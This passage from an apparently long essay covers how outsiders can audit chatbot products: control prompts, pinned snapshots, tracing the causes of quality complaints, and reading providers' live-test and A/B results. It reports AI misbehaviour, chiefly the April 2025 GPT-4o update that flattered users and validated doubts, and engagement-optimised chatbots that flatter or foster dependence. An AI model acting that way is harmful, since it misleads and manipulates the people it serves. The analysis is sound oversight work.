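| Full transcript, including failed replies and notices | Others can score the answers again, even after the model has gone |
| Control prompts and all the answers to them | They show whether the product changed during the audit |

Kaplan's experiments show that the reasoning setting can completely hide a change in a model. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, its answers to test questions looked the same as those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, the same model's behaviour grew steadily worse as the harmful share rose. An auditor who tested at one setting in March and another in June could mistake the change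 of setting for a change in the model, or miss a real change.

Control prompts are a short, fixed list of questions that the auditor sends in every session, whatever else she is investigating. Ideally, the answers to each question are evenly split. She should send the list at the beginning and end of each session, because a difference between the two sets of answers suggests that the version changed partway through, for instance when she used up an allowance.

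### Separating drift from a difference between accounts

Suppose the auditor and her colleague each sent 300 medical questions (the numbers here are invented). The product refused 12% of the questions from the auditor's account A in March and 30% of those from her colleague's account B in April. The gap is more than five times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But the product may have changed between March and April, or the accounts may always have differed, and the two figures don't show which.

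They could if both accounts had run the same questions in both months. The table shows three patterns that would each have produced the two original figures.

| | A, March | A, April | B, March | B, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The product changed for both accounts | 12% | 30% | 12% | 30% |
| The accounts differed all along | 12% | 12% | 30% | 30% |
| A change reached only account B | 12% | 12% | 12% | 30% |

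To recognise the third pattern, the auditor subtracts A's change from B's, which gives (30 − 12) − (12 − 12) = 18 points. This combines the noise of four figures, so it needs about twice as many answers per session as a comparison of two figures to be equally precise. Here 300 are still enough, since 18 points is about 4.3 standard errors. Either a staged rollout or an A/B test could produce this pattern. If account A also begins to refuse 30% in May, a rollout becomes more likely, though the provider may instead have ended a test and given everyone the winning variant.

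The two accounts should run at the same hour and not merely in the same month, as in Jennifer Wang and colleagues' synchronised comparison.

The auditor may also have changed something herself, such as the model that grades the answers. She can check by sending the same questions to a pinned snapshot, a fixed version that she requests by name through the API. If the snapshot's score rises in April along with the others, her grading probably caused the rise.

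### When to use a pinned snapshot

Researchers can also make a pinned snapshot the main object of a study. Others can then request the same model by name, and any difference in their results is much less likely to come from a new version. This is the best choice for questions about the model itself. But the app and the API can behave differently, so even a perfectly repeatable study of a snapshot may describe a product that no ordinary user has used.

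Snapshots also disappear. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialised ones such as the chat variants, and sometimes only two weeks for previews. It will shut down gpt-5-2025-08-07 on 11 December 2026, 16 months after the date in its name. If researchers started a paper on that first date and took a year to write and publish it, critics would have about four months to repeat the work. OpenAI has already removed two of the API names closest to ChatGPT, chatgpt-4o-latest in February and gpt-5-chat-latest in July.

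It is not always clear what happens to an alias when a dated snapshot is shut down. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer asked whether the name gpt-5-mini would keep working after gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07 shut down. An alias that kept working would be convenient for a business but worse than an error message for an auditor, because her script would continue with a different model.

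Another company sometimes still offers a snapshot that its developer has retired. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon's cloud service listed it until 10 September. However, such a copy may behave differently. For example, Microsoft's Azure filters content by default for OpenAI models, while OpenAI's own API does not.

Auditors of the app should use a pinned snapshot only as a control, and should claim no more in their published finding than the record supports. For example, they could report that "between 2 and 6 March, the app refused 18% of these questions on 60 paid accounts in the United States that displayed GPT-6 Sol", which later evidence can confirm or correct. The broader claim that "GPT-6 Sol refuses 18% of medical questions" would also require that all 60 accounts had the same version, and that it was still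 in use when the report came out.

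## Tracing a reported change in behaviour to its cause

Many investigations of chat products start with complaints instead of a planned test. Users say a chatbot has become forgetful or careless, and by the time an auditor hears of it, the provider may already have changed the product again. The auditor has no control prompts from before the trouble began and can't tell at first whether the complaints have one cause, several or none. Three incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI show how such complaints were traced to a cause, because in each case the company eventually gave an account that outsiders can compare with users' reports.

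### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, reads and edits files and runs commands for the user. In early March 2026, users began to complain that its work had got worse. On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three separate changes to the product, none of which affected the API.

In the first change, on 4 March, Anthropic deliberately lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In the company's own tests, medium effort was much faster and slightly less intelligent. A message in the product explained the new default, and users could switch back, but most did not. Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April.

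The second was a bug. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation as a record of why Claude made each edit. On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the app cleared it again on every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and users saw repetition and odd choices. The clearing also stopped the system from reusing stored parts of the conversation, which Anthropic believes caused separate complaints about usage allowances running out too fast. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

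On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, 100 words in a final reply. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt and ran a broader set of evaluations to see what each line did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company withdrew the word limits on 20 April.

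| Dates in 2026 | Which of the three were live | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| 4–26 March | Lower default effort | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| 26 March–7 April | Lower default effort and the reasoning bug | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| 7–10 April | The reasoning bug | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| 10–16 April | None | None |
| 16–20 April | The length limit | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The dates in the table make the complaints fairly easy to sort. In March nobody outside Anthropic had this information, and users with the same subscription could honestly disagree. Someone who had set the effort to high by hand would not have noticed the first change, and someone who finished every session in one sitting would never have encountered the bug. Anthropic also released Opus 4.7 on the same day as the length limit, so users who disliked the results could easily have blamed the new model. Together,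 the reports looked like one vague decline that came and went.

Anthropic's engineers also had trouble finding the cause. They started looking into the reports in early March but could not at first tell them apart from the usual variation in feedback. Two unrelated experiments then made the bug harder to reproduce. One was an internal test of message queuing. The other changed how Claude Code displayed its reasoning, which happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so the engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. Finding and confirming the cause took them over a week.

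Users therefore noticed first, and they waited about seven weeks from 4 March for a full explanation. They could have shown quite a lot without Anthropic's help. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls (the actions Claude takes, such as opening a file). Laurenzo found that Claude had moved from researching first towards editing first. Session files are much better evidence than memory, because they record what the tool did on each date. But if these files all came from one person or team, they have the same weakness as a large number of answers from a few accounts. They also don't show whether the cause was a lower effort setting or lost reasoning, since either could make Claude edit too soon.

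The length limit would have been the hardest of the three to detect from outside. If the 3% drop took a pass rate from 80% to 77%, the formula for comparing refusal rates gives about 2,900 tasks with the limit and 2,900 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. A tester would have had four days to run them.

Only Anthropic's records could settle some questions about the incident, and a few of these remain open. Anthropic wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models. That is hard to reconcile with the first change unless "models" excludes their settings, because Anthropic knew that medium effort scored slightly lower. The company thought the gain in speed justified the lower score, but later called this the wrong tradeoff. A commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that the real purpose of clearing old reasoning was to save Anthropic money. Anthropic described the change as an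 efficiency measure that would reduce users' costs and waiting time. The symptoms would have been the same with either motive, so no outside test could distinguish between them.

### Three faults at Anthropic in August and September 2025

The faults of the previous summer were in Anthropic's servers, not in one app. According to the company's account, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), a routing error on 5 August started sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a coming version with a much longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). The error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its machines increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

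Two more faults began on 25 and 26 August. The first was a wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips, which occasionally made very unlikely words likely, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers. The second came from a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a chip. The compiled code sometimes dropped the most probable candidate when Claude picked its next word. This affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and probably some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the fault came and went depending on whether engineers had debugging tools on. A workaround from December 2024 had masked this fault until Anthropic removed the workaround in August.

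The routing error shows why users' experiences can differ so sharply. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that after one request went to the wrong server, follow-up messages usually went there too. Suppose 1,000 people each send 50 messages and 2% of the messages go to the wrong server (the numbers are invented). If each message is routed independently, about 640 people get at least one bad reply, most of them only one or two. If the first message determines the server for the rest, 20 people get 50 bad replies each and 980 get none. The provider's dashboard shows 2% in both cases, but in the second, the 20 people affected will hear from everyone else that nothing is wrong.

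Real routing lay between these extremes. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. On 9 September, *Model output quality* (2025), the incident log on Anthropic's status page, had given the figure as "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. Both can be true, because the first is a share of users and the second is a share of requests. Even if only 0.8% of requests were misrouted, someone who sent 45 independently routed messages would have about a 30% chance of at least one being misrouted. An auditor who is told only the share of requests affected should therefore also ask for the share of users affected and the number of bad replies the worst-affected users received.

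Users again noticed first. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints* (2025) dates the build-up of complaints mainly to late August, which fits the jump on the 29th. Anthropic published its notice on 9 September, about 11 days after that jump and 35 days after the first fault. Its evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Complaints rose on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine change.

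The first official account was incomplete, listing two faults and saying that Anthropic was still looking into reports about Opus 4.1. The blog post *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025) objected that Opus 4.1 had been awful too, and had lost track of a 7,000-word document after 2,000 words. The later account confirms that the wrong TPU setting affected Opus 4.1 from 25 to 28 August. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, pointed out that Anthropic had already reported a 56.5-hour fault in Opus 4 and 4.1, which may be the same one. The blogger's complaint is still only partly explained, because the wrong setting produced stray characters, which doesn't account for the model losing track of a document.

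The end date also changed. The notice said the routing error ended on 4 September, but according to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, Anthropic corrected the routing logic that day and the correction did not reach every platform until 18 September. An auditor who tested on 10 September and relied on the notice could have assumed a service was repaired when it was still faulty.

Outsiders could have offered a screenshot of Thai text in an English answer as good evidence of a fault, since a working model almost never makes that mistake. They could also have compared suppliers. At its peak, the routing error affected 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service, Bedrock, and less than 0.0004% on Google's, while the other two faults affected neither. If the same questions got worse answers through Anthropic than through Amazon, the cause was more likely to be in Anthropic's servers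 than in the weights. But only someone with Anthropic's logs could have linked the bad replies to particular servers and to the change of 29 August.

### ChatGPT's safety routing in September 2025

In OpenAI's case, the change was intended. On 2 September 2025, the company announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. It did not give a start date.

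On 27 September, users found that a different model was answering some of their messages. The data that ChatGPT's servers send to the app with each reply named a model called gpt-5-chat-safety. By the next day, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had said in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced that OpenAI had "started testing a new safety routing system", that it worked message by message, and that the switch was temporary. Confirmation took about a day, compared with weeks for the faults at Anthropic. Users could cite the model's name, and OpenAI did not need to find a cause because it had built the system on purpose.

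*Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025) is the most detailed outside account and is based on 48 exchanges with ChatGPT. Lex reports that a plain request to condense the last reply stayed with the selected model, while a similar request that began by praising "Nexus", Lex's name for the chatbot, went to the safety model. From this and other examples, Lex concluded that the router reacted to affection and talk of the chatbot's personality, not to distress, and called the evidence irrefutable.

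Lex's comparison is a useful lead, but its conclusion goes too far. The two requests came at different points in a conversation, and OpenAI had said that its router takes account of context. If the router were switching half of all messages regardless of their wording, a single pair would show this pattern a quarter of the time. Sending each version 20 times, in fresh chats and in random order, would have been a much better test. Lex also treats acute distress as the only case OpenAI had announced, but the notice gave it as an example. Still, the two statements did differ. The Decoder also noted that Turley's phrase, "sensitive and emotional topics", covered more than the earlier post had described.

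Turley added that ChatGPT would name the active model if a user asked. Cai and colleagues found that models often misidentify themselves, so its answer is reliable only if OpenAI supplies the current name with each message. The label in the app's data is better evidence, but it also comes from OpenAI. If the servers had returned the name of the model the user had selected, outsiders would have had to rely on statistical comparisons of the replies. Only OpenAI's logs could show what share of messages the router switched, how often it did so by mistake, and whether all users were in the test.

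### Misrouting in 2026

A similar switch affected programmers in February 2026. On 12 February, a subscriber to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, noticed that GPT-5.3-Codex had been slower and had felt different since that morning. The subscriber turned on the tool's detailed logging and posted the result on the discussion site Hacker News as *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026). The log listed a December 2025 snapshot of GPT-5.2 as the model that had answered.

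A safety check probably caused the substitution. On OpenAI's forum, a participant in the thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* quoted an OpenAI notice saying the company planned to tell users when checks for suspicious cybersecurity activity had rerouted them. A commenter under a Hacker News post by usefulposter wrote that a bug had wrongly flagged some users and seemed to have been fixed, but this is the commenter's account, not OpenAI's. The forum participant suspected an A/B test of different Codex models. The log doesn't support that suspicion, because the safety check explains the substitution without an A/B test.

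OpenAI (2026) reported a failed deployment on the same day, which made part of ChatGPT's server fleet reject requests and caused errors in some Codex operations. The failure began at 1:20 p.m. Pacific time (21:20 UTC), 39 minutes after the log entry at 20:41 UTC. Someone who knew only the date of the entry might well have blamed the failure for the strange answers.

Other reports were never traced that far. In *Three possible bugs*, a subscriber wrote that requests to the Pro model seemed to go to GPT-5.5 mini, but acknowledged that the problem might be specific to one account. Without a log entry or a comparison with another account, no one can tell whether such a report reflects a switch to another model or an ordinary run of weak answers.

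### When a staged release contains a fault

One could object that these incidents support more staged releases. Applying the length limit to 1% of users first would have reduced the harm and given Anthropic a comparison group. At a million sessions a day, a 1% release produces 10,000 sessions on the first day, well above the 2,900 in the earlier calculation, though the company would need some way to score them.

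Anthropic seems to agree, since it promised to gradually roll out any change that might make Claude less intelligent, with "soak periods" in which only a small group has the change. It had relied partly on employees using the product before or alongside the public as an informal first stage, but this failed because too few of them were using the same build as customers.

However, limiting a release to a small share of users offers no protection if nobody recognises the fault. In August 2025, the routing error stayed at about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests for 24 days. The error was accidental, but like a planned staged release, it limited the damage and left too little evidence for anyone to act on. If traffic was steady, those 24 days produced as many bad requests as 29 hours at the peak rate of 16%. The reasoning bug appeared only after an idle hour, so engineers who watched a trial release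 for 30 minutes would have missed it.

Failed requests are much easier to contain. OpenAI's 12 February deployment reached only some server clusters, but these carried most of ChatGPT's traffic, and successful requests fell by about 35% in the worst five minutes. The failure lasted 20 minutes, and nobody had to judge the quality of an answer to end it.

Gradual release also makes tracing harder for outsiders. Complaints jump when a change reaches everyone on one day, but rise slowly if the provider spreads it over three weeks. That slow rise looks much like what happens when a story gains attention online.

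### From a complaint to a cause

An auditor should start by finding the date of each bad reply, not the date of the complaint. People often complain only after reading that others have the same problem, so a wave of posts may follow a news article rather than an actual change. She can ask each person for the last good result and the first bad one, with times and transcripts. In the forum thread *Temporary issue or best available model has been actually downgraded* (2026), users established that two models had worked in Codex on 9 March and were unavailable on the 10th, which left a window of about a day. They also found that both free and paid plans were affected, which made it unlikely that OpenAI had simply withdrawn the models from free users.

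Status pages can help date a change, but their wording is ambiguous. Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes failed requests, not worse answers. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) gave neither symptoms nor a cause when it first appeared on 27 October.

Next she should group the reports by product, plan, model and habits of use, and do the same for people who have not had the problem. Suppose 36 of 40 Claude Code users who complain that Claude forgets things had returned to an old session (again, the numbers are invented). That means little if nearly everyone does so, but if only 8 of 40 users without the problem had done so on the same days, old sessions are the obvious possible cause to investigate. The two groups should be about equally active, because heavy users are more likely both to return to old sessions and to complain.

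The auditor can then compare the app with the API. In spring 2026, the API would have given normal answers while Claude Code gave worse ones, which suggests a cause in the app, its settings or its instructions. In August 2025, the API had the same faults as the app, which suggests a cause in the servers or the model. With GPT-5.3-Codex, according to the forum participant's quotation from OpenAI, an API customer who triggered the safety check would get an error message rather than a substitute model. Because the app and the API often differ anyway, a single comparison after the event proves little. The auditor also needs earlier results, or evidence that the gap between the two closed when the provider made its repair.

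She can also test a suspected cause through the API. Claude Code's effort setting is a value that the app sends to the API, so anyone could have run the same tasks at high and medium effort and measured the difference. Anyone could also test the length limit by running tasks with and without that line in the instructions. These experiments show whether a change can produce the symptom, and the dates and groups show whether the change was in place when users had the problem.

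A reproducible case is more useful than many complaints, and Anthropic said that users who sent feedback or posted specific examples helped it find and fix the 2026 problems. For the reasoning bug, an outsider could have opened ten pairs of sessions on the same task, left one session in each pair idle for 70 minutes, and then asked Claude in both to explain an earlier edit. If Claude had failed to explain it in 7 of the 10 idle sessions and 1 of the 10 others, a difference that large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. The outsider would also have needed to run the test outside the command-line version, because the display experiment was hiding the bug in that version.

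Once the auditor has a date, an affected group and a reproducible case, she can ask the provider a narrow question. The blogger who complained about Opus 4.1 asked Anthropic for its change logs, routing percentages and exact rollout times. That list is nearly complete, but I would add the share of users affected, the internal and public experiments running at the time, and the date the repair reached the last account. If the provider declines to answer, the auditor can still report that behaviour changed for this group between these dates, and whether the API changed too, but she should not name a cause.

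If the provider answers, she should run her reproducible case again after the stated repair. A Reddit user reported that the length instructions were still in Claude Code's prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal. This is only one person's report, though InfoQ treats it as independent confirmation, and the user's paraphrase ("short and concise") does not match the line that Anthropic published. The user may have found a different instruction, or a copy of the app without the update. Comparing the full text of the prompt before and after 20 April, and noting the app's version number for each copy, would show which.

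## Reading a provider's own live-test results

Providers often cite a live test to show that a change was good for users. xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) announced a new version of the company's chatbot on 17 November. From 1 to 14 November, xAI had sent preliminary builds to a growing share of users in a "silent rollout". xAI reported that the new version won 64.78% of blind comparisons with the old one. The announcement omits the number of comparisons and whether users or another model judged them. A reviewer needs both details, and much more, before accepting the figure as evidence that users were better off.

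### What a live test measures

Most live tests count things people do while using the product. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Chai Research, defines several such measures for the company's app, where chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. The table also includes side-by-side preferences.

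| Measure | What the provider counts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Thumbs up and down, or stars | Users may reward a reply for agreeing with them |
| Side-by-side preference | How often the new version's reply wins | It judges single replies, not weeks of use |
| Retention | Share of users who return on a given day after their first conversation | Dependence counts the same as usefulness |
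| Conversation length | User messages per session | A poor answer that needs three follow-up questions raises it |
| Retry rate | Share of replies the user asks the chatbot to write again | Users don't retry an answer if they fail to notice it is wrong |

These measures can also change for reasons unrelated to what the chatbot writes. When Chai's researchers delayed each reply by one second, conversations became 3% shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6% shorter. If a new model is faster than the old one, some of its apparent advantage may come from speed.

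Providers with a narrower product can choose measures closer to what users need. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes live tests of customer-service agents that combined a satisfaction survey with the self-service rate, or how often customers manage without a human. A customer who gives up in frustration might count as self-service, but would probably lower the survey score. General chatbots have no obvious equivalent pair, because people use them for needs as different as help with spreadsheets and support in grief.

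The live test usually comes late in the process. *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025), a paper on recommendation software, describes a funnel in which cheap offline tests eliminate most candidates and only a few reach real users. Live tests take weeks and can need millions of users to detect small effects. By the time the result arrives, the company has already invested in the change and usually wants to launch it.

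### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case of a favourable live test leading to a bad launch. In its post-mortem of 2 May 2025, OpenAI described four kinds of review that a model goes through before release.

| Review | What it checks | Result in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good, but no launch test tracked sycophancy |
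| Expert testing ("vibe checks") | Whether the model feels right to experienced staff who talk to it | Some testers found it slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly help for malicious users, plus high-stakes questions such as those about suicide | Did not stop the launch |
| Small A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), describes how OpenAI chose the update. Engineers made many versions of GPT-4o, kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety, and tested those on some users. The best performer was a version staff called HH. According to four employees, users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager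 to keep conversations going and to praise the user, and staff set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

OpenAI then chose to rely on the numbers over the testers' judgment. It began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI later acknowledged more serious effects, including validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

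OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the problem together. One of them used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training reward, which weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy. This also helps explain why the A/B test missed the problem. The test partly measured users' approval, which OpenAI had partly trained the model to earn, so it was less independent of the training than it looked.

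Users in the test liked a model that the public mocked within two days. This may be because a rating or a side-by-side choice concerns one reply, and a compliment that is pleasant once can be tiresome by the fiftieth message. The loudest critics may also have been a minority whose dislike barely affected the average. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement after the rollback, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account does not say how many users were in the test, how long it ran or how large their preference was, so outsiders can't check any of these explanations.

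Willison thought the biggest mistake was letting the evaluations and A/B tests overrule the expert testers. But one correct warning doesn't establish that the testers' judgment should always take priority. Outsiders would also need to know how often the same testers had disliked an update that turned out to be harmless.

The rollback did not remove the problem entirely. The restored version, GG, dated from late March, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, as too sycophantic. If the control group in the April test used GG, as seems likely, the test compared HH with a model that was already too flattering. An A/B test measures only the difference between two versions, so if a provider always compares the new version with the last one, small changes can add up to a large one that no single test shows.

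### What OpenAI promised and what followed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give expert testing more weight and to improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests. It said it would announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations, and would sometimes have volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before launch.

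The promise to test for sycophancy has the best public evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports sycophancy scores of 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model and 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better), measured on a fixed set of messages that resemble real use. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common than with GPT-4o for free users and 75% less common for paying users. A live test can therefore measure a harm as well as user satisfaction, if the provider chooses to look for it.

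These results are encouraging but incomplete. OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5, so measuring the model with a similar score might overstate the improvement. The card doesn't give the number of live replies in the sample or the share that were sycophantic to begin with. It also counts replies rather than users, so the few users who receive the most flattery may have seen no improvement.

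Later reports cover more kinds of harm. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), an update on 3 October 2025, which the company worked on with more than 170 mental health experts, reduced unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65–80%. In its 2026 report on GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI wrote that it had reviewed safety during live experiments and seen no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. It also said it would investigate differences between its offline and live results.

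Readers have to take other announcements more on trust. When OpenAI made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier", it said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, but it gave no figures in the notice, which a user quoted in the forum thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*. The company's release notes for 28 May 2026 announce a change to the style of GPT-5.5 Instant, in keeping with the promise to publicise subtle updates. They describe easier reading and better pacing, and the only drawback they mention is the removal of a writing tool called canvas.

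OpenAI said it planned an opt-in phase "in some cases", a promise that is hard to check because no single launch without volunteers would break it. The live figures for GPT-5 came from A/B tests. An opt-in phase would settle some objections about consent, but volunteers tend to be enthusiasts, so their reactions may not predict everyone else's.

OpenAI had intended to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 but removed it only on 13 February 2026, according to *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026). It was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy.

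### Why a small test misses a rare harm

Even if a provider counts the right harms, its test may include too few people to detect them. Suppose a serious harm affects 2 in every 100,000 users a week, and a new variant doubles this to 4 (the numbers are invented). For events this rare, the formula for comparing refusal rates simplifies. With *p*₁ and *p*₂ as the two rates, an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires this many users in each group:

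*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁ + *p*₂) / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)² = 7.84 × 0.00006 / 0.00002² ≈ 1.2 million.

In a one-week test of that size, the provider should see about 24 cases in the control group and 47 in the group given the new variant. With 100,000 users per group, it would expect 2 and 4 cases, and would have less than a 5% chance of finding a significant difference. With 10,000 per group, there is a 67% chance that nobody given the new variant suffers the harm. The provider could then truthfully report that it saw no cases, but zero cases among 10,000 people rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 30 per 100,000, which is 15 times the original rate.

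More common problems are easier to detect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported OpenAI's estimates that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These signs appeared in conversations, and ChatGPT didn't necessarily cause them, but the estimates provide realistic baseline rates.

| Problem | Starting rate per 100,000 users | Users per group to detect a doubling | Users per group to detect a 10% rise |
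|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harm in the example | 2 | 1.2 million | 82 million |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 70 | 34,000 | 2.4 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 150 | 16,000 | 1.1 million |

All these figures hold only if the provider identifies every case correctly. If its detection software flags 10 harmless users in every 100,000, the rates in the first row rise from 2 and 4 to 12 and 14, and the provider then needs about 5.1 million users per group.

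A provider as large as OpenAI could run the bigger test, since two groups of 1.2 million are less than 0.3% of ChatGPT's weekly users. The test would cause about 24 extra cases of the harm, whereas launching the variant to all 900 million users would cause about 18,000 extra cases a week. A company with only a million users couldn't run such a test and might never learn from its own data that it had doubled the harm.

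Offline tests can avoid both the numbers problem and the extra cases. The provider can collect conversations in which people show signs of distress and run them through both versions, instead of waiting for these rare conversations to occur. If the old version mishandles 2% of them and the new one 4%, about 1,140 conversations per version are enough for 80% power. But because the conversations are already written, this method can't show how a person would react to three weeks of replies from the new model.

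A reviewer should ask for both offline and live results. In its report on GPT-5.1, OpenAI said that its offline tests are close to a worst case, often using long conversations that already contain bad replies from earlier models, while live measurements show how common a problem is in actual use. On the offline mental health tests, GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than the early October version, though better than the August version. A live average might not have shown this decline.

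OpenAI has also tried to estimate harm rates before release by testing models on conversations that resemble its real traffic. In its report on GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI said that in earlier research this approach could predict whether a model would cause very significant increases in harmful replies. That is useful, but the doubling in the example might be too small or too rare to detect this way. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI again used real conversations with identifying details removed.

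### Choosing updates by whether users return

A provider can also cause harm through a long series of tests that each look harmless. An update to a chatbot rarely changes only the behaviour its designers had in mind. Some side effects make the chatbot more useful, while others keep people talking without helping them. The chatbot might flatter more, end every answer with a suggested next question, or encourage people to treat it as a partner. It might also avoid admitting ignorance, which makes users less likely to try a competitor. If the provider launches only updates that raise retention, both kinds of side effect accumulate even if no employee wants a manipulative product, because the retention figure doesn't distinguish between them.

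Each live test ends in a decision to launch or reject an update, which carries at most one bit of information. A hundred decisions a year therefore carry at most 100 bits. By comparison, a provider can train on millions of user ratings, so live tests have probably not shaped chatbots much so far.

The effect can be faster when a provider picks the best of several versions, as OpenAI did with HH. Suppose it tries five, and usefulness and flattery vary independently among them and contribute equally to return visits. The version with the most return visits will, on average, be about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean in both usefulness and flattery. Choosing one version out of five takes only 2.3 bits of information. Real tests are noisier, so the gain per round would be smaller, but in the same direction every time.

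Training on users' reactions influences a chatbot much more than choosing between finished versions does. Chai's 2023 paper is a rare published example with results. The researchers trained a small reward model, a program that scores possible replies, on records of users' behavior. The chatbot then wrote four replies to each message and sent the highest-scoring one. In a 30-day live test, the researchers compared three reward models with an unmodified chatbot, giving each a separate group of new users.

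| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will continue the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user will not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10% of new users would normally still be active on day 30, the best system would have raised that to about 13%. The paper doesn't give the actual starting rate, and it still contains placeholders such as "X%" in place of some results.

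The reward model that lengthened conversations most had the smallest effect on retention. Chai usually began with a 12-hour test of conversation length and ran a retention test only if a system beat the previous best. Under that procedure, Chai could have rejected the second model in the table, which improved retention about twice as much as the first. (The difference between the two is about two standard errors, if the paper's margins are standard errors.) A short test can therefore mislead a company even about which model best serves its own commercial goal.

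The paper defines success as engagement and reports no measure of harm. The researchers could not tell from their results whether the extra users who stayed for a month were happier, lonelier or simply entertained. That uncertainty matters more for an app whose chatbots act as friends than it would for a game.

OpenAI's reply to this kind of criticism is that it watches return visits because they show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to", as its spokesperson Hannah Wong told Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Return visits often do show this, and the Chai results give the argument some support. The second reward model made conversations only slightly longer but raised retention by a quarter, which suggests that people came back because they were more satisfied with the replies, not because the chatbot had kept them talking.

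Users can be satisfied with a chat model without benefiting from it. In a month-long study that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 981 people used ChatGPT daily, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have caused these outcomes, or people who were already struggling may have used it more. Either way, a provider that counts every extra visit as a success will count these users' visits too. It could learn more by asking a sample of users after a month whether its model had helped them, and by checking separately whether the gain in visits came from people who were already using it for hours a day.

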